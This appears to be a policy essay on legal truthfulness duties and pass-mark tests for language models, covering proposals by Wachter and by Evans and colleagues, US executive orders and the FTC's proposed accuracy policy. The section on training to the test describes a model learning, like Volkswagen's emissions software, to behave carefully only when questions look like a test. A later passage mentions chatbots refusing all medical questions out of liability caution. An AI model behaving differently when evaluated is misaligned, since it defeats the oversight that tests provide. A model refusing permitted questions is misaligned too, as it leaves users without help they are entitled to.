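In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry more about subtle errors than obvious hallucinations. They use the term "careless speech" for confident, plausible answers that contain small inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found few, most of them limited to particular sectors, professions or state bodies.

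Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty on providers of general and specialised language models to minimise careless speech. A provider would have to align its models with "ground truth", use diverse and representative sources, report on how it does this, and involve the public when a topic is contentious. The proposal includes no benchmark, and they insist that no public or private body should be the sole arbiter of truth.

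### The harm and who pays for it

Some of the harm is easy to see, as when a taxpayer misses a deadline or a chatbot falsely calls a man a murderer. The best evidence against the first premise is the British trial in which people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines. If people would otherwise use a source that is no better, a rule that keeps some chatbots off the market may not help them.

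But that trial measured average learning about four political topics, and one wrong drug dose can do serious harm even if the average answer is fine. Wachter and colleagues fear wider damage to science, education and shared knowledge, for which the evidence is weaker. They describe this damage as cumulative and hard to measure, so a trial could miss it, but a government would also struggle to show that a test had reduced it.

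A test could even increase harm, because people may check a certified model's answers less often. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, but users check only 10% of its answers instead of 50%. If checking catches every error, undetected errors fall only from 2% of answers to 1.8%. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this risk but still expect total harm to fall, and they recommend extra precautions where the stakes are high.

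One objection to the second premise is that customers prefer accurate products, so competition should be enough. Developers have improved their scores on honesty tests without any law requiring it. Evans and colleagues still expect the market to supply too little truthfulness, because research on making models truthful also benefits competitors, some of the benefits of trustworthy models go to society in general, and users can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't notice. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter said that current incentives reward companies for limiting their liability rather than for making models more truthful.

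According to *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), developers also argue that the companies and consumers who use a model are chiefly responsible for the accuracy of its output, because those users decide what it is for. They are partly right, since a company's instructions can make a model much less accurate. But the company can't change how the developer trained the model, and a consumer can change even less. It would make more sense to test the finished product and require the developer to give its customers the information they need than to place the whole duty on the developer or the users.

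### Political control of the reference answers

The third premise fails if the answer key is wrong, and a government that writes the key could impose its own views. Officials acting in good faith can also get the key wrong. Evans and colleagues describe a public health agency that wants its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 is airborne. The World Health Organization had publicly denied this in March, so a test based on official guidance might have marked the right answer wrong. Officials could also deliberately choose judges who share their views, and later judges might treat the early rulings as precedent.

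The paper suggests several safeguards. Adjudicators should rely on outside evidence instead of their own earlier rulings. A model should be free to express almost any view with a suitable caveat, such as that the official adjudicator would probably consider the statement false. Having several evaluating bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but more likely that some group captures at least one. If models had to satisfy every body, a single captured body could block a truthful model.

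These safeguards could work well where evidence can settle the question and the government wants it settled, but they are weaker when the people who appoint the judges prefer a particular answer. The American record is some cause for concern, since the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change from its risk framework, and the US institute's test for party narratives covered only China's.

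### Training to the test, guessing and outdated questions

If a test decided whether a company could sell its model, the company would train the model to pass. That can be useful, because a model that has learned the rules for government benefits for a test can also explain them to claimants. But training can also raise the score without improving ordinary answers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test conditions and reduced emissions only then. A language model could similarly learn to be more careful with questions that look like part of a test.

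Fresh, secret questions stop a model from reciting memorised answers, but they don't solve this problem. Evans and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could try to make released systems state falsehoods and publish the results, as consumer groups do for other products. These organisations could use ordinary accounts and word their questions as real users do. They might also catch a developer that had certified one version and sold another.

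A badly designed pass mark could also reward guessing or constant refusal. Besides penalising wrong answers in a combined score, a rule can set separate limits. Suppose a model must answer at least 80 of 100 questions correctly and no more than 3 wrongly:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 90 | 10 | 0 | Fails |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | Fails |
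| Declines when unsure | 86 | 2 | 12 | Passes |

This largely answers the objection, although somebody has to justify both limits. A model with 79 right answers and no wrong ones would fail, which would be hard to defend if the main aim were to prevent false statements.

Keeping a test up to date is harder. The negligence standard deals with this by rising as AI improves, without any change to the law's wording. In 2021 GPT-3 said that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and its developers might have argued that such mistakes were unavoidable. A current model can easily recognise the superstition, so asserting it as fact would now be negligent.

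But if the standard depends on what other models can do, repeating an error would not count as negligent when all the leading models had learned it from the same sources. Smaller developers would also have to keep up as richer competitors raised the standard.

Even an up-to-date test may miss much of what misleads people. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models* that treating hallucination only as factual error understates its significance. An answer can be one-sided without containing a false sentence, and the short questions that are easiest to defend in court are the least likely to reveal this.

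### The cost of compliance and free-speech law

A fixed-price test costs small firms more relative to their size. A $500,000 certification would take 0.001% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, and 10% if it were $5 million. Evans and colleagues also warn that large firms might lobby to keep expensive rules in place, and that rules that are costly to follow but cheap to evade favour unscrupulous companies.

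A government could reduce this problem by running the test for free or exempting small developers. Evans and colleagues also discuss a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the standard and licensed private regulators compete to enforce it. Competition could lower the price, but if developers choose their regulator, the government has to make sure they can't choose the most lenient one.

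A strict test could also exclude falsehoods that people want, such as fiction. The paper answers that a model can say it is telling a story, and can protect secrets by declining to comment. But it must decline consistently. If an assistant declined to say whether its owner was ill only when the owner was ill, the refusal would reveal the illness.

In the United States, constitutional law may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, so the First Amendment can protect even a deliberate falsehood. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) cites two other Supreme Court decisions in arguing against a federal proposal on AI accuracy. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* gave video games full First Amendment protection, on the principle that a new medium doesn't change the basic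 rules. *Moody v. NetChoice* treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as protected editorial activity. A developer's decisions about how its chatbot discusses history are arguably similar.

The comparison is less convincing for a chatbot that tells people when to file a tax return, since they use it for information, not for its maker's opinions. ACLU (2026) argues that some uses of AI models are speech or editorial activity under the First Amendment and others are not. A general pass mark would cover both, which makes it the hardest kind of test to defend. A government has more freedom when it buys a product for its own use, so a purchasing test is probably safer than a condition on all sales.

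### "Truth-seeking" as a hard case

Executive Order 14319, which set the "truth-seeking" rule for federal purchases, shows how these arguments apply to political subjects. Its supporters have a good example in the order's description of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. The historical facts are not in dispute, and an agency that wants an accurate history lesson has good reason to reject such a product. Supporters can also point out that the resulting contract terms contain no official list of correct answers.

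Critics can point to the order's other principle, "ideological neutrality". It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and links this to concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are partly subjects of research. A model could accurately report studies of bias in hiring and still draw a complaint from an official who considers the subject ideological. If officials' complaints decide what the rule means, the lack of an answer key is a weakness, because a supplier can't know in advance which answers will be acceptable.

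An answer key might not help either. It is settled that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, but Trump has repeatedly denied losing. His administration would find a question about who won awkward to include, and leaving it out would make the test less useful. An accurate answer also doesn't guarantee trust. Evans and colleagues note that Trump's supporters trusted Fox News less after it called the election for Biden.

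A supporter could reasonably reply that every buyer has to judge quality and that the order requires nothing more. That argument is persuasive for the historical pictures but less so for contested subjects, where a later president could keep the words "truthful" and "objective" and have officials complain about an entirely different set of answers.

### State laws and "truthful outputs"

A second order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, extended the dispute to state laws, claiming that some require developers to alter their models' truthful outputs. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* recounts that the order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws. The commission published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026,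 almost four months late, and took comments until the end of the month. No final version seems to have appeared.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the FTC's reasoning. Companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems, so consumers reasonably expect accurate output. A company that deliberately steers the output towards some other goal is therefore likely to be deceiving them unless it clearly discloses this. Its motive doesn't matter, even if it was obeying a state law. The FTC argues that a state law requiring such deception conflicts with federal law, which overrides it.

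The main example is Colorado's AI Act, which the FTC says "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models to advance the state's ideology. Colorado has since revised the act, but Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* reports that the FTC sees the same problem in the new version. The FTC says AI companies could still be held liable when their customers' use of a product leads to discrimination. The Justice Department had already joined a federal lawsuit in April, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

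Whether correcting for discrimination makes a model less accurate depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a company's male and female staff are equally able, but its managers have promoted 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A tool trained on those decisions will rate men higher. If the developer removes that gap, the tool will predict promotions less accurately but measure ability more accurately.

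The FTC's concern would be justified in other cases. If a law pushed a developer to equalise predictions of a disease that is more common in one group, doctors would get worse information. But this doesn't show that every correction suppresses the truth. The State Attorneys General (2026) agree with the FTC that consumers value accuracy, but reply that models are biased to begin with and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that more than a decade of research contradicts the FTC's view. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), written by lawyers who advise technology companies, argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models and what "accurate" means.

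The proposal's basic aim has broader support than its treatment of state law. The Washington think tank FDD agrees in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI answers is a consumer protection issue, but considers the proposal incomplete. The opposition crosses the usual political lines. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and the free-market Cato Institute raises the same objection.

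The proposal's legal force is also doubtful. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that obeying a state law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no power to override one in this way. A policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). Such statements usually summarise settled law, but TechFreedom (2026) found that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appeared to have produced a ruling on the merits. The courts would have to decide whether the proposal's legal theory is right.

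The proposal concerns whether a company is open about its model's design. Despite its title, it doesn't set a standard of accuracy, and the FTC says that hallucinations alone are not a violation. A developer might therefore be safe if its model gets 30% of answers wrong because of technical limits, but might not be if it secretly steered 1% of answers. Applied consistently, the proposal would also cover a supplier that quietly changed its public model to please federal buyers.

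### Alternatives to a pass mark

Governments could require developers to publish truthfulness scores without setting a minimum. They would not have to decide how accurate a model must be, and American courts have been more willing to accept compulsory disclosure of uncontroversial facts about a product than limits on speech. The law would still have to name the benchmark and settings, and few consumers would read the results, though professional buyers and journalists would get more use out of them. Two former FTC advisers have proposed a large campaign to inform the general public about how far to trust AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The campaign would be cheap but would not change the models.

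A calibration target would require a model's stated confidence to be justified. For example, at least 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence or more would have to be right. Suppose a model gives that much confidence to its answers on 800 of 1,000 easy questions and gets 740 of those right, or 92.5%. On 1,000 harder questions, it gives that much confidence to only 300 answers and gets 276 right, or 92%. It passes both tests, even though it gives far fewer correct answers with high confidence on the second. A government could therefore replace old questions without resetting the target, provided the model didn't become overconfident on harder ones.

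The target would need to include a minimum number of confident answers, because otherwise a model could pass by never claiming more than 89% confidence. The target also would not solve the political problem, because testers would still need reference answers to know which confident answers were right.

Courts can impose liability after harm without a benchmark, because they can examine a single statement and its consequences. Wachter and colleagues find a promising model in a German case about Google's autocomplete. The head of a food supplement company sued because the search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" next to his name. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2013, although the suggestions only reflected what other people had searched for. Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but once someone reported a violation, it had to prevent similar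 ones.

Lawsuits work well for a serious falsehood about one person. But if a wrong answer costs 10,000 people $100 each, hardly any of them will sue unless they can bring a joint claim, even though the losses total $1 million. The EU product liability rules that Wachter and colleagues examined mainly cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so most careless speech falls outside them. Liability could also make developers too cautious, since a developer whose chatbot refuses every medical question is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over its answers.

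The remaining alternative is to make tests binding only in fields with settled answers. Benefits rules are the best candidate. The government makes those rules, so it isn't imposing an opinion about the world when it writes the reference answer for an income limit. Officials can update the answer key on the day a rule changes and test the finished product with real claimants' questions. Medicine is harder because experts disagree about some treatments and guidance differs between countries, but a test could be limited to questions such as the maximum dose on a drug's approved label.

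Wachter and colleagues would consider this too narrow, because a duty limited to a few fields would miss the gradual damage that worries them most. Evans and colleagues are more open to it. They suggest trying out standards in tightly defined domains, and say that where falsehoods are especially harmful, a minimum level of truthfulness may be justified even if no current system can reach it. The test would then keep every product out of the field until one met that minimum.
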